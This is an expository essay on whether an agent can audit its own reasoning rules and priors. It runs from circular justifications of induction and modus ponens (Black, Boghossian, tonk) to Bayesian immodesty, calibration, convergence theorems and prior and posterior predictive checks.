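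Black would reject the counter-inductor's argument because we have independent reasons to think the counter-inductor's rule is faulty. Salmon asks what we should say if we had never noticed the fault. Black aimed for something more modest than answering Hume. He thought that if we already know that an inductive rule is fairly good, we may use it to discover that it is better or worse than we thought. He conceded that someone who rejects all inductive arguments will reject this one too.

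The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends rule-circular arguments with the principle that a way of reasoning is innocent until proven guilty. We have to start from the rules we already use, and we have no specific reason to distrust induction, whereas counter-induction has usually led to false conclusions. This seems reasonable for an inductor, but a counter-inductor also starts from the rule he already uses, and he does not regard its record of false conclusions as a reason to distrust it.

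### A defence of induction by deduction

Hans Reichenbach tried to defend induction without using it. Salmon (1957) explains and defends the approach in *Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?* Suppose someone wants to estimate how often a coin lands heads in the long run. The ordinary inductive method is to use the frequency observed so far. If that frequency tends to a limit, then by the definition of a limit, her estimates will eventually come as close to it as she likes and stay that close. A counter-inductor might use one minus the observed frequency. If the coin's long-run frequency of heads is 90 per cent, his estimates will approach 10 per cent, and more tosses won't correct them.

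Herbert Feigl called this kind of justification *vindication*. It shows that a method suits an aim, without deriving the method from other accepted rules. Salmon adds that if any method of prediction works, induction should work too. For example, if clairvoyants could reliably foresee the future, someone using induction could discover this from their record of predictions.

Since Reichenbach's argument is deductive, a counter-inductor who wants accurate estimates and can follow a short proof could use it to find the fault in his own rule. The argument gives the inductor less reassurance, because the frequency may have no limit, and even if it has one, she cannot learn from the proof how many tosses she needs. Other methods also converge on the limit. Someone who adds 1,000/n to the observed frequency after n tosses will eventually get close to it, though after 1,000 tosses she will still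 be adding 1, which is absurd. Salmon claimed only that Black had given no good reason to stop looking for an adequate justification of induction, not that anyone had yet found one.

### Carroll's tortoise

One might hope that deduction is easier to justify. The basic rule *modus ponens* permits someone who accepts "p" and "if p, then q" to infer q. Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895) shows why it is hard to argue for a rule like this to someone who does not use it. The Tortoise accepts two premises, A and B, from which a conclusion Z plainly follows, but he does not infer Z. Achilles persuades him to accept a further premise:

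C. If A and B are true, Z must be true.

Achilles writes this down in his notebook, but the Tortoise still does not infer Z. So Achilles gets the Tortoise to accept D, the claim that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise then accepts E, which adds D to the list of conditions. When the narrator returns some months later, the notebook is nearly full and the Tortoise thinks they have written down a thousand and one steps.

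Achilles keeps giving the Tortoise new premises, but the Tortoise lacks the readiness to infer Z from the premises he already has. Salmon uses the story to defend Black against the charge that his rule is a hidden premise. If every argument had to include its own rule as a premise, nobody could finish one.

The story also matters for a self-audit because an agent that does not reason by modus ponens cannot acquire the rule just by accepting the sentence "modus ponens is valid". It would need the rule to reason from that sentence to particular conclusions. Boghossian and Wright (2024) discuss a related difficulty, which Saul Kripke raised about adopting basic logical rules, in *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic*. Conversely, an agent may decide that one of its rules is bad and keep using it out of habit.

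### Boghossian's defence of basic logic

Salmon gives an example of a deductive rule supporting itself: if snow is white, then modus ponens is valid; snow is white; so modus ponens is valid. He gives a parallel argument for the fallacy of *affirming the consequent*, which infers p from "if p, then q" and q: if affirming the consequent is valid, then coal is black; coal is black; so affirming the consequent is valid. In elementary logic, "if p, then q" is true whenever q is true, so anyone who knows that coal is black can accept both premises of this second argument. The argument for modus ponens is harder to accept, because its first premise is true only if modus ponens is valid.

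In *Knowledge of Logic*, Boghossian (2001) claims that a rule-circular argument can justify a belief in modus ponens. His example uses a truth table, which lists when a compound sentence is true. Suppose "p" and "if p, then q" are both true. According to the table, if they are both true, then q is true. So q is true. This last step uses modus ponens, the rule the argument is meant to justify.

He thinks that if we banned arguments of this kind, we could have no justification for believing in basic logic. W. V. Quine hoped to justify logic by experience, choosing whichever combination of logic and scientific theory best fits our observations. But we would need logic to compare the combinations. A sceptic who concludes that basic logic cannot be justified has a similar problem, because his argument uses deduction.

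But if we allow rule-circular arguments, we also have to deal with those that support bad rules, such as the two rules for Arthur Prior's invented connective *tonk*. The first lets one infer "A tonk B" from A, and the second lets one infer B from "A tonk B". Using both, one can start from "it is raining", infer "it is raining tonk the moon is made of cheese", and conclude that the moon is made of cheese. Crispin Wright showed that a tonk-user can construct a rule-circular argument for the first rule, and an argument for the second goes the same way. Boghossian also discusses a rule that permits one to infer "all snow is white" from anything. To defend it, one assumes an arbitrary P, infers by the rule that all snow is white, and concludes that if P, then all snow is white.

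Boghossian tries to exclude these rules by asking what gives logical words their meaning. He thinks "if" means what it does because people who use it are disposed to make certain inferences, probably including modus ponens. Without these dispositions, a person could not have beliefs containing "if", and so could not ask whether modus ponens is valid. He concludes that if a rule helps give a word its meaning for someone, she is entitled to reason by that rule before she has justified it. She can then use it in an argument for its own validity.

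Tonk fails this condition because its rules do not give it a possible meaning. Suppose A is true and B is false. The first rule preserves truth only if "A tonk B" is true, and the second only if it is false, so no truth table for tonk can satisfy both. The snow rule lets one infer "all snow is white" from any premise, and it fails because it is not part of the meaning of "all" or any other word in that sentence.

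A rule of inference may not be justified just because it is part of a word's meaning. Imagine villagers who call anyone with a mole on the left hand "marked", and who infer that anyone "marked" is dangerous. They seem to understand the word because they are ready to make both inferences, but together these lead them to conclude that someone is dangerous because of a mole. Boghossian later required that the rule constitute a *non-defective* concept, as *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori* (2023) explains. This might exclude "marked", but the villagers would have to recognise that their concept is defective. Schechter and Enoch, in *Meaning and Justification*, argue that facts about meaning or concepts cannot fundamentally explain why we are justified in using modus ponens.

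### Whether the exclusion of tonk is circular

The argument that excludes tonk itself uses logic. We reason that if A is true then "A tonk B" must be true, suppose that A is true, and infer by modus ponens that "A tonk B" is true. We then reject tonk because its rules would make the same sentence both true and false, which relies on the principle that no sentence can be both. Boghossian admits that he would also need modus ponens to persuade a doubter that this rule helps give "if" its meaning.

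He replies that a person can meet his condition without knowing that she does. She is entitled to use modus ponens if it in fact helps give "if" its meaning for her, so the circularity of the argument for the condition does not affect her justification. Alston defended perception in a similar way, and his defense leaves the same difficulty for a self-audit. Someone checking her own rules has to judge which of them meet the condition, and a tonk-user can use tonk to prove that tonk meets it. She starts from any truth, such as "grass is green", infers "grass is green tonk 'tonk' has a coherent meaning", and concludes that "tonk" has a coherent meaning.

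A tonk-user can also prove that tonk has no coherent meaning, because she can prove anything. If she avoids contradictions, she has a good chance of noticing that something is wrong. The snow rule's error is harder to detect, since its only special conclusion is that all snow is white, which is false but consistent. To correct the error, an agent that relied on the rule would need to see dirty snow and then give up the rule rather than distrust what it saw.

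Boghossian accepts that his argument will not persuade someone who really doubts modus ponens. He thinks we can have good reasons for a belief even if they cannot persuade a sceptic. *Knowledge of Validity* similarly says that defenders of rule-circular arguments offer them to people who already reason by modus ponens and want justification for believing that it is valid.

### Examining a rule with all the others

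Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, defends this kind of self-examination in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). He asks whether he should trust his brain, and whether he should trust Occam's razor (the preference for simpler explanations). He can answer only by using his present brain and ways of reasoning, but he distinguishes this from declaring that an assumption needs no examination. Even if an agent has to use a rule while checking it, the agent can still ask where the rule has failed and change the rule if its record is poor.

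Yudkowsky describes minds that think an event becomes less likely the more often it has happened. If someone asks why they keep using a prior that never works, they reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!" This kind of expectation is sometimes reasonable. If an urn starts with ten red and ten white balls, and someone removes three red and six white, the chance that the next ball is red rises from 1/2 to 7/11, even though most of the balls removed were white. These minds are wrong to expect this pattern everywhere.

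Yudkowsky thinks natural selection would soon have eliminated counter-inductive brains, which gives us some reason to trust our own. But our evidence for natural selection depends on induction, so this argument would not help a counter-inductor. He accepts that his reasoning goes in a loop here, and he does not expect to find an argument that would convince a mind with no rules of its own.

Yudkowsky distinguishes loops in which a rule is used to justify itself from a sheet of paper that reads "everything on this sheet is true" and "a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams". The sheet would read the same whatever the mass of helium was, and nothing about how it was written would make its figure likely to be right. The inductor at least consults a record that would have been different if her rule had failed. But the counter-inductor consults the same record and draws the wrong conclusion from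 it. Yudkowsky relies on common sense to tell a useful loop from a worthless one, which is little help to an agent that needs to check its own common sense.

His advice helps most when an agent has a bad assumption and good ways of examining it. For example, he thinks religious people often lose their faith because they notice unanswered prayers, or find that the creation story makes no sense even on their own religious premises. Someone who refused to examine his faith would miss these problems. This leaves open how an agent should revise individual beliefs once it finds a conflict among them.

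### What good and bad rules make of the same test

An agent with good rules can use them to learn where they work best. Suppose that, of the inductor's 100 predictions, all 60 about the weather were right, but only 30 of the 40 about other people's behaviour were. By induction, she should now trust her predictions about people less than those about the weather. Black had this kind of improvement in mind. If Boghossian is right about modus ponens, an agent that already reasons by it can also use it a few times to justify the belief that it is always valid.

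The counter-inductor will misread the same records. He will trust his rule most about the weather, where it has always been wrong, and less about people, where it has been right 10 times out of 40. His audit therefore adds a false belief about his rule to the false beliefs the rule has already given him, and he may rely on it more. His best chance of discovering the mistake is to use a rule that doesn't share it, as he could by working through Reichenbach's proof. But a counter-inductor who also reasoned with tonk could follow that proof and then "prove" it wrong.

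## Why a prior rates itself as accurate

The counter-inductor expects his rule to succeed because he uses that rule to make the estimate. An agent that assigns probabilities and makes no arithmetic mistakes faces a similar problem when it estimates the accuracy of its own prior. David Lewis studied this problem as a choice between *inductive methods*, meaning systematic ways of letting evidence determine how strongly one believes each hypothesis. A person who wants accurate beliefs has to estimate which method is most accurate, and she needs an inductive method to make that estimate. *Immodest Inductive Methods* (Lewis, 1971) compares this to choosing among consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines, where the reader has to know which magazine to read before she can look up which one is best.

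### Immodest methods

Lewis calls a method *immodest* if someone who uses it to compare methods will estimate that it is at least as accurate as any rival. Even a fortune-teller's crystal ball can be immodest, so the condition is easy to meet. But Lewis thinks a method that fails it is worse, because anyone who trusts that method should believe its estimate that a rival is more accurate and switch to the rival. Someone who follows such estimates can settle only on an immodest method, so Lewis concludes that immodesty is necessary for a good method but not sufficient.

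The requirement would be more useful if few methods met it. Lewis tried it on a family of methods that Rudolf Carnap had described. In these methods, a person adds λ imaginary things, split equally among the possible kinds, to her real sample. She then uses each kind's share of the total as the probability that the next thing will be of that kind. Suppose she draws three red balls and one white one. With λ = 2, she adds one imaginary ball of each colour and gives red a probability of 4/6, or about 0.67. With λ = 0, she gives it 3/4, and with λ = 100, she gives it 53/104, or about 0.51. A larger λ makes her learn more cautiously from experience.

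Lewis proved that on Carnap's measure of accuracy, exactly one method in the family is immodest on any given evidence. If an agent has no evidence, or if everything in her sample is of one kind, that method is λ = 0. After drawing a single red ball, she would have to be certain that any other ball is red. Lewis found this plainly unreasonable and preferred to change the measure of accuracy rather than give up immodesty. The result also depends on how one estimates accuracy. If the estimate disregards circumstances that the evidence has already ruled out, every method in the family is immodest on any evidence, so requiring immodesty does not help the agent choose among them.

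### The Brier score

For a single yes-or-no event, simple algebra shows why an agent prefers its own probability. Suppose an agent gives rain tomorrow a probability, or *credence*, of p, and a rival gives it q. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared distance between a forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. The rival will lose (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it doesn't. The agent thinks rain has probability p, so it expects the rival to lose

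p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the rival's credence, q. The term (p − q)² is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise, so the agent expects its own credence to do better than any other.

An agent with credence 0.8 in rain expects to lose 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and expects a rival with credence 0.6 to lose 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. The rival expects to lose 0.24, and expects the agent to lose 0.28. If it rains on 60 per cent of such days, the rival is right, and their average losses match the rival's expectations. The agent could not have discovered this from its own comparison, which relied on the mistaken 0.8. It would have to record its losses and notice that they averaged 0.28 a day instead of 0.16.

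A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if every agent expects its own credence to score better than any other. The Brier score is strictly proper, but the plain distance between forecast and outcome is not. By that measure, an agent with credence 0.8 in rain expects a loss of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 from its own credence, but only 0.20 from a credence of 1. To minimise its expected loss, it would become certain of rain without learning anything. Avoiding this is a good reason to measure accuracy with a proper rule, and it resembles Lewis's reason for rejecting Carnap's measure. But an agent using a proper rule should not be reassured to find that it scores best by its own estimate, since every agent gets that result.

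Immodesty doesn't prevent learning. An immodest agent prefers its own credence to a rival's when both have the same evidence, but it may still expect to do better with more. Suppose it thinks a coin is equally likely to land heads 90 per cent of the time or 10 per cent of the time. Its credence in heads is 0.5, so its expected squared error on a toss is 0.25. If it watched one toss first, it would become 90 per cent sure of the coin's bias and would give a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 to the next toss landing the same way. Its expected squared error would then fall to 0.82 × 0.18, or about 0.15, so it has a reason to watch the toss.

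The same preference holds over any number of forecasts. If the agent and a rival have the same information every day, the agent expects to lose less than the rival on each day they disagree, and therefore less in total.

### Calibration over the long run

A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, it rains on 30 per cent of the days for which he gives rain a probability of 30 per cent. This seems a more objective test because it compares his forecasts with what happens. Dawid (1982) proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a Bayesian forecaster who learns each day's weather before forecasting the next must be certain that he will pass this test.

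The theorem applies to any set of test days picked by a rule that uses only information available the day before, such as "days after rain" or "days with a forecast near 30 per cent". Let pₖ be the proportion of the test days up to day k on which it rains, and let fₖ be the forecaster's average forecast for those days. The forecaster gives probability 1 to the claim that if there are infinitely many test days, pₖ − fₖ tends to zero. The rule cannot use the day's own weather, because a tester could then select only dry days and make any forecaster look bad.

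The proof starts from the difference between each day's outcome and the forecast. The forecaster expects this difference to be zero on average, given everything he knows, because otherwise he would have made a different forecast. Its variance is at most 1/4. The proof divides the difference on the first test day by 1, on the second by 2, and so on, and adds up the results. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … has a finite sum, the expected square of this running total never exceeds about 0.41. By a standard theorem, the total then converges to a finite value with probability one, which is possible only if the average difference tends to zero.

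Every expectation in this proof comes from the forecaster's own prior. Suppose that each day he names a temperature that he thinks the next day's maximum has an even chance of exceeding, and that over many years 80 per cent of the maxima exceed it. He must still give the next maximum a probability of one half of exceeding the temperature he names, because that is how he chose it. Dawid points out that the forecaster must treat the whole series of outcomes as independent tosses of a fair coin, and so must dismiss the possibility that he is miscalibrated, however strong the evidence. If he corrects his forecasts because of his poor record, he abandons the probabilities he started with.

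This result shook Dawid's confidence in the Bayesian theory. He thought forecasters should treat their own probabilities as a statistician treats a system built for medical diagnosis, using them only while they seem to work. He could not make this advice fit the theory, and he admitted that following it might not improve the forecasts. Joseph Kadane was less worried. In a comment published with Dawid's paper, he observed that someone who is certain it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day has coherent beliefs, so coherence never guaranteed that a person's beliefs would fit the weather. Kadane also thought that nobody could have the kind of prior the theorem assumes, since it would have to anticipate every future discovery about the weather.

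*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proved that no prior is calibrated whatever the weather does, which answered a question Dawid had raised. For any forecaster, we can imagine weather that depends on his forecasts. If he gives rain a probability x of one half or less, it rains with probability x + 1/2. If he gives it more than one half, it rains with probability 1 − x. It then rains on 80 per cent of the days when he says 0.3 and on 20 per cent of the days when he says 0.8, and no forecast he can make is right. Real weather does not respond to forecasts like this, but the example shows that for every prior there are possible worlds in which the forecaster remains miscalibrated forever, and he is certain from the start that he is not in one of them.

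### Convergence to the truth

Bayesians have often answered the charge that priors are subjective by pointing out that evidence eventually overwhelms them. Two theorems support this answer. The first, Joseph Doob's, concerns a single agent. As *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) summarises it, if the data are rich enough to identify the true hypothesis, and that hypothesis lies in the *support* of the agent's prior, then the agent assigns zero prior probability to the set of data sequences on which it fails to converge to the truth. A hypothesis lies in the support if the agent gives positive probability to every range of hypotheses around it, however narrow.

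David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that agents with different priors are certain their opinions will come together, if they agree about which events have probability zero and see the same evidence (explained in Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, 2018, *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*). Suppose two people watch the same coin. One starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and after r heads in n tosses she gives heads a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2). The other starts with a strong suspicion that the coin favours heads, and gives it (r + 9)/(n + 10). They begin at 0.5 and 0.9. After 60 heads in 100 tosses they are at about 0.60 and 0.63, and after 600 heads in 1,000 tosses they differ by less than 0.004.

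In both theorems, "with probability one" means with probability one according to the agent's own prior. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) gives the example of someone who starts out certain that a coin has a one-third chance of landing heads. She will converge to the truth only if the coin has exactly that bias, and she gives probability zero to every other bias. The theorem is true of her, but it guarantees nothing if the coin has a different bias.

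### Belot's charge of orgulity

Belot argues that this problem often affects more than just dogmatic people, and that an agent who spreads her probability over all the hypotheses may still fail to reach the truth. David Freedman showed in 1963 that for a process with finitely many possible outcomes, such as tossing a coin or rolling a die, a prior leads to the truth about the chances whenever the truth lies in its support. But if there are infinitely many possible outcomes, an agent can have the true hypothesis in the support of her prior and still become more and more confident of a particular false one.

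In Belot's main example, an agent sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s one digit at a time and wants to know whether it is periodic. The digits might record, second by second, which of two points on Saturn's moon Hyperion is closer to the planet. Any finite run of digits could be the start of a periodic sequence or a non-periodic one. Belot's low standard for success requires only that the agent's credence that the sequence is periodic eventually stay at or above one half if it is periodic, and below one half if it is not.

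Belot calls her prior *open-minded* if, whatever finite run of digits she has seen, further digits could still move her credence that the sequence is periodic to the other side of one half. If her prior is open-minded, we can build a sequence that defeats her. It starts with digits that convince her that the sequence is probably periodic, continues with digits that bring her credence below one half, then with digits that raise it again, and so on for ever, so she changes her mind infinitely often. If her prior is not open-minded, some run of digits will settle the question for her permanently, and she will then be wrong about some of the ways the run could continue. So every prior fails on infinitely many sequences, and it assigns probability zero to the whole set of sequences on which it fails.

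Belot adds that for open-minded priors, failure is *typical* in a topological sense, which can be explained with a game. Two players take turns adding a block of digits to a growing sequence. A set of sequences is negligible, or *meagre*, if the second player can always keep the finished sequence out of it. Here, she can use each turn to push the agent's credence above one half and then below it, so the sequences on which the agent eventually stops wavering form a meagre set.

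Belot objects that Bayesians have to be certain of success, not that they fail, since any other way of guessing would run into the same trouble. A person might reasonably adopt a prior as the best one available while thinking it has some chance of misleading her in the long run, but the theory forbids this. Belot calls the resulting attitude *orgulity*, an old word for pride. In *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013), he makes a similar complaint about Dawid's theorem, because every Bayesian forecaster is certain of being calibrated yet fails on typical sequences.

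### Replies to Belot

Cisewski and colleagues reject typicality as a standard of modesty. Someone who believes that a coin is fair is certain that the proportion of heads will tend to one half. The sequences in which this happens form a meagre set, so this ordinary belief would be immodest by that standard. If she instead gave every meagre set probability zero, she would have to be certain before tossing the coin that the proportion of heads would swing all the way between 0 and 1 forever, which is a very strong opinion.

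This reply keeps the usual axioms of probability but weakens what modesty requires. Cisewski and colleagues ask whether investigators who disagree can use shared evidence to resolve their disputes, rather than whether each investigator doubts her own success. But agreement is a poor substitute for doubt if the investigators have all given the truth probability zero. Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, also deny that Belot relied on conditions as strong as the ones Cisewski and colleagues attack. Even without the claim about typicality, Belot can object to an agent being certain that she will avoid sequences she knows are possible.

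Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, accepts that some doubt about convergence is reasonable and allows for it by giving up the axiom of *countable additivity*. Under this axiom, if infinitely many events can be listed one after another and exclude each other, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Without it, an agent could believe that someone had picked a whole number while giving each number probability zero.

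A simple case shows how this can block convergence. Suppose an agent is 50% confident that a machine will print only 0s. Otherwise, the agent thinks, the machine will print 0s up to some point and then a 1, with each particular point having probability zero. Any run of 0s rules out only finitely many of these points, and their total probability was zero. The agent therefore stays 50% confident that the machine will print only 0s, however many it sees, even if that is what happens. The agent can work this out in advance, so it gives its own failure to converge a probability of 50%.

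Countable additivity would prevent this. Suppose the agent thinks that if a 1 is coming, it has a 1/2 probability of coming first, 1/4 of coming second, and so on. After ten 0s, the agent's credence that the machine will print only 0s is 1/(1 + 1/1024), or about 0.999.

Elga claims only that an agent may have such doubts, not that it must. Allowing them means giving up countable additivity, which is a serious loss because mathematicians need it to prove the strong law of large numbers and many other results that hold with probability one, as *Beyond finite additivity* explains. *Beyond finite additivity* also defends a rule that would forbid lotteries like the one in the example, but it leaves open whether to accept countable additivity. Nielsen and Stewart extend Elga's approach to what they consider the best version of Belot's argument. Dawid had expected that giving up the axiom would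 not change the general conclusion about calibration. Elga's agent also relies on its prior for the probability of its own failure, so it may be badly wrong about that too.

Simon Huttegger attributes the trouble to questions about infinity. In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015), he argues that convergence theorems are much less worrying if we read them as claims about learning from a large but finite number of observations. This reading keeps the axioms but weakens the conclusion, because an agent would no longer take the theorem to guarantee an answer to a question that only an infinite sequence could settle.

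Huttegger later changed the mathematics as well. *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022) uses *nonstandard* probabilities, which can be infinitely small but still above zero. The agent then expects to converge only on hypotheses that finite evidence can approximate, and can assign a real probability to failing on some of the others. For example, it might be confident that it will learn a coin's bias, but not that it will learn whether an endless sequence is periodic. Huttegger regards this as a refinement of the standard theorem rather than a revision of it. It is perhaps the most attractive reply for an agent auditing itself, because it separates questions where more evidence should help from those where it may not. But it does not tell the agent whether its prior has ruled out the truth about an ordinary question.

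### Hypotheses with probability zero

Suppose a forecaster is certain that each day's weather is like an independent toss of a fair coin, when in fact each day repeats the previous day's weather 90 per cent of the time. She gives rain a probability of 0.5 every day, and because it rains on half of all days, her record looks good overall. But it rains on 90 per cent of the days after rain. Her average Brier penalty is 0.25 a day, while someone who knew the pattern would average only 0.09.

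If she had given this pattern a prior probability of one in a thousand, she would soon have discovered it. Each repeat is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as probable if the pattern is real, and each change is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as probable. After thirty days with 27 repeats and three changes, her probability for the pattern would be about 0.98. But if she starts at zero, Bayes' theorem multiplies the likelihood by zero every time, so her probability stays at zero however many days she observes.

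*Cromwell's rule*, named by Dennis Lindley, is the advice never to give probability zero to anything possible. Nobody can follow it completely. A coin, for example, has so many possible biases that no prior can give each exact value a positive probability. This usually does no harm. Someone who treats all biases as equally likely gives zero to a bias of exactly 0.6, but she gives positive probability to every range around 0.6, so she can still become confident that the bias is very close to it. But if she has ruled out a whole range that contains the true bias, more tosses won't correct the mistake. If she considers only biases between 0.5 and 1 and the true value is 0.3, her estimate will move towards 0.5 and stay there.

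### Priors over priors

An agent that doubts its prior might try to express the doubt by assigning probabilities to several priors. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.7 to a prior on which rain has probability 0.8, and a weight of 0.3 to one on which rain has probability 0.6. Its overall credence in rain is then

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74.

The agent can calculate a probability for any other event in the same way, so the two priors and their weights amount to a single prior. Applying the Brier calculation to this prior, the agent expects a loss of 0.1924 with a credence of 0.74, 0.196 with 0.8 and 0.212 with 0.6. It therefore prefers the mixture to either original prior and to every other credence, even though it had some doubt about both originals. If it is also unsure about the weights, it can assign probabilities to different weights, but averaging over these again produces a single prior.

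Mixing priors can still be worthwhile, because the agent can learn which one predicts better. If it rains, the weight on the first prior rises from 0.7 to about 0.76. The person who gave equal weight to every bias of a coin was using such a mixture, which let her adapt to whatever coin she had. But a mixture gives an event probability zero if all the priors in it do.

The agent could instead add a new hypothesis when someone thinks of it, giving it some of the probability held by the old ones. This can correct a zero probability, but it is not an application of Bayes' theorem, and the usual guarantees may not hold. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that an earlier proposal for adding hypotheses loses the guarantee that the agent's predictions will come to match those of the true hypothesis. An endless supply of new hypotheses that fit all the past data but make false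 predictions could keep misleading the agent. The paper offers a modified procedure that restores a version of the guarantee by preventing old evidence from favouring a newly proposed hypothesis.

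## What data can reveal about a faulty prior

An agent that gave the true hypothesis zero probability cannot come to believe it by updating, but it may still notice that its predictions keep going wrong. To do so, it has to compare the data with what its prior led it to expect, and Bayes' theorem does not include that comparison.

Suppose a technician thinks the temperature of a cold store is probably within a degree or two of its target. Her prior for the deviation, in degrees, is normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. Her thermometer's errors are also normally distributed with variance 1, and it now reads 4 degrees above the target. Her prior and the thermometer are equally precise, so by Bayes' theorem her new estimate is halfway between the prior mean and the reading, at 2 degrees, with a variance of 1/2. She is now 95 per cent sure that the deviation is between about 0.6 and 3.4 degrees.

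If the thermometer had read 0, her estimate would have been 0, again with a variance of 1/2. She is therefore just as confident after a surprising reading as after an expected one, and she cannot tell from her posterior alone that something may be wrong.

### Prior predictive checks

To look for a warning, the technician can work out which readings she should have expected. A reading is the true deviation plus an error, each with variance 1, so her *prior predictive distribution* for the reading is N(0,2). Its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, so a reading of 4 lies 4/√2 ≈ 2.83 standard deviations from the centre. Under this distribution, the probability of a reading at least that far out, in either direction, is about 0.005.

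The statistician George Box proposed this kind of check in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). AFIT, the US Air Force's graduate school, explains it in guidance for people who test new systems, because a tester could otherwise choose a prior that makes acceptance inevitable.

An agent can also run a version of the check before collecting data. *Principled Bayesian Workflow* recommends working out what a prior implies and comparing the result with what experts already know. If a prior for adult heights has a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 50 cm, it implies that about one adult in forty is shorter than 70 cm. Anyone can see this is wrong without measuring anybody. But this version only finds conflicts between the prior and the agent's other beliefs, so it will miss a mistake they share.

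A surprising reading does not show which assumption is at fault. The technician assumed both a prior for the store's temperature and a *sampling model*, which describes how readings arise from a given temperature. In *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, Evans and Moshonov (2006) recommend testing the sampling model first. If it passes, the next step is to check for a *prior-data conflict*, where the data would be unsurprising for some values of the unknown quantity, but the prior gives those values little probability.

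Suppose the technician reads 3.9 and then 4.1. The readings agree well, so she has no reason to doubt the thermometer's stated accuracy. Their average of 4 has a predictive variance of 1 + 1/2, which puts it 3.27 standard deviations from 0, with a tail probability of about 0.001, so she should suspect her prior. If she had read −1 and then 9, the average would again be 4, but the two readings would differ by about seven times the standard deviation she expects for their difference. She should then suspect the thermometer, and it would not yet make sense to test her prior with it. Evans and Moshonov prove that once she knows the average, the other details of the readings depend only on the sampling model and carry no information about the prior.

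They also distinguish whether a conflict exists from whether it matters. After 100 readings with an average of 4, the tail probability would fall to about 0.00007, but her estimate would be 3.96. With more readings, the evidence that her prior was bad grows stronger, but the prior does almost no harm to her estimate.

A vague prior, however, passes the check easily. If the technician had started with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, a reading of 4 would have had a tail probability of 0.69. Someone who treats every bias of a coin as equally likely never finds a conflict, no matter how many heads come up in a fixed number of tosses. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence in favor of a prior, because an agent can pass by predicting very little.

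### Bayesian objections to the check

Under the technician's assumptions, such an extreme reading has a probability of 0.005. To conclude that she should start to doubt those assumptions when it occurs, she needs a further norm, such as "distrust a prior when the tail probability is below 0.01", and she cannot derive this norm from the prior.

Box (1982) accepted this. He thought science alternates between estimation, for which Bayes' theorem is sufficient, and criticism. Bayes' theorem can be used to compare the plausibility of several models, but only on the condition that one of them is true. Box concluded that the most essential part of criticism needs a different justification, based on how often data like those observed would occur if the model were right.

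Many Bayesians dislike the extra norm. Some see no need to check a prior that expresses a person's sincere beliefs, since a conflict with the data would not necessarily lead her to give it up. Evans and Moshonov reply that knowing about the conflict is at least informative, particularly for other people who will use the results. An agent auditing itself has an even better reason to want to know, because it is trying to decide whether to keep its sincere beliefs.

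Another objection is that a tail probability depends on outcomes that did not happen. Suppose a woman gives every bias of a coin equal probability, then sees 99 tails followed by one head. If she had planned to toss the coin 100 times, every total from 0 to 100 heads was equally probable, so the check gives no warning. If she had planned to stop at the first head, the probability of needing at least 100 tosses was only 0.01, so it does. The tosses and her posterior are the same in both cases. Evans and Moshonov, who discuss this kind of example, point out that anyone who adopts the second plan assumes the coin can land heads, so a prior that gives weight to probabilities of heads arbitrarily close to zero does not suit it. This explains the difference but will not satisfy someone who thinks the woman's plans are irrelevant to what the tosses show.

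Bayesians also object that an improbable result counts against one hypothesis only if another makes it more probable. The technician could have given a 1 per cent probability to a refrigeration failure, after which the deviation would follow N(0,100). A reading of 4 is about seven times as probable if the refrigeration has failed, so her probability of a failure would rise from 0.01 to about 0.07. This is a much smaller change than a tail probability of 0.005 might suggest, and it follows from Bayes' theorem without any added norm. But she can make this calculation only if she has thought of the failure beforehand. A tail probability can prompt her to look for an explanation she has not thought of, which seems a good enough reason for an agent to use one as an alarm, though not as a measure of the probability that the prior is wrong.

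### When every available hypothesis is false

Suppose a gambler is certain that a coin lands heads either 40 per cent or 70 per cent of the time, and thinks these equally likely. The coin is actually fair. After 50 heads in 100 tosses she is 99.9 per cent sure of the 40 per cent hypothesis, and after 500 heads in 1,000 she is practically certain of it. Updating has made her more confident in a false hypothesis because it is closer to the truth than the only alternative she considered.

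She can catch the mistake with a *posterior predictive check*, which compares the data with what her updated beliefs predict for a repeat of the experiment. If the coin lands heads 40 per cent of the time, 1,000 tosses should produce about 400 heads, with a standard deviation of about 15. The actual count of 500 is more than six standard deviations away, and she can discover this without having considered that the coin might be fair.

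Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi defend such checks in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010). They think good Bayesian work resembles testing a scientific theory, in which people fit a model, look for predictions that fail, and use the failures to build a better one. With enough data, an analyst could reject almost any model now in use, so Gelman and Shalizi treat a rejection as a guide to improving the model rather than a disaster.

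Posterior predictive checks have two limitations. First, the agent uses the same data to form its predictions and to test them. Under the technician's posterior, a new reading has mean 2 and variance 1.5, so her reading of 4 is only 1.63 standard deviations away. The tail probability is about 0.10, compared with 0.005 before she updated. Second, the agent must choose which feature of the data to compare. The forecaster who treats each day's weather as an independent toss of a fair coin will find about the right number of wet days. She will discover her error only if she counts how often one day repeats the last, which might be 27 times in 30 instead of the expected 15.

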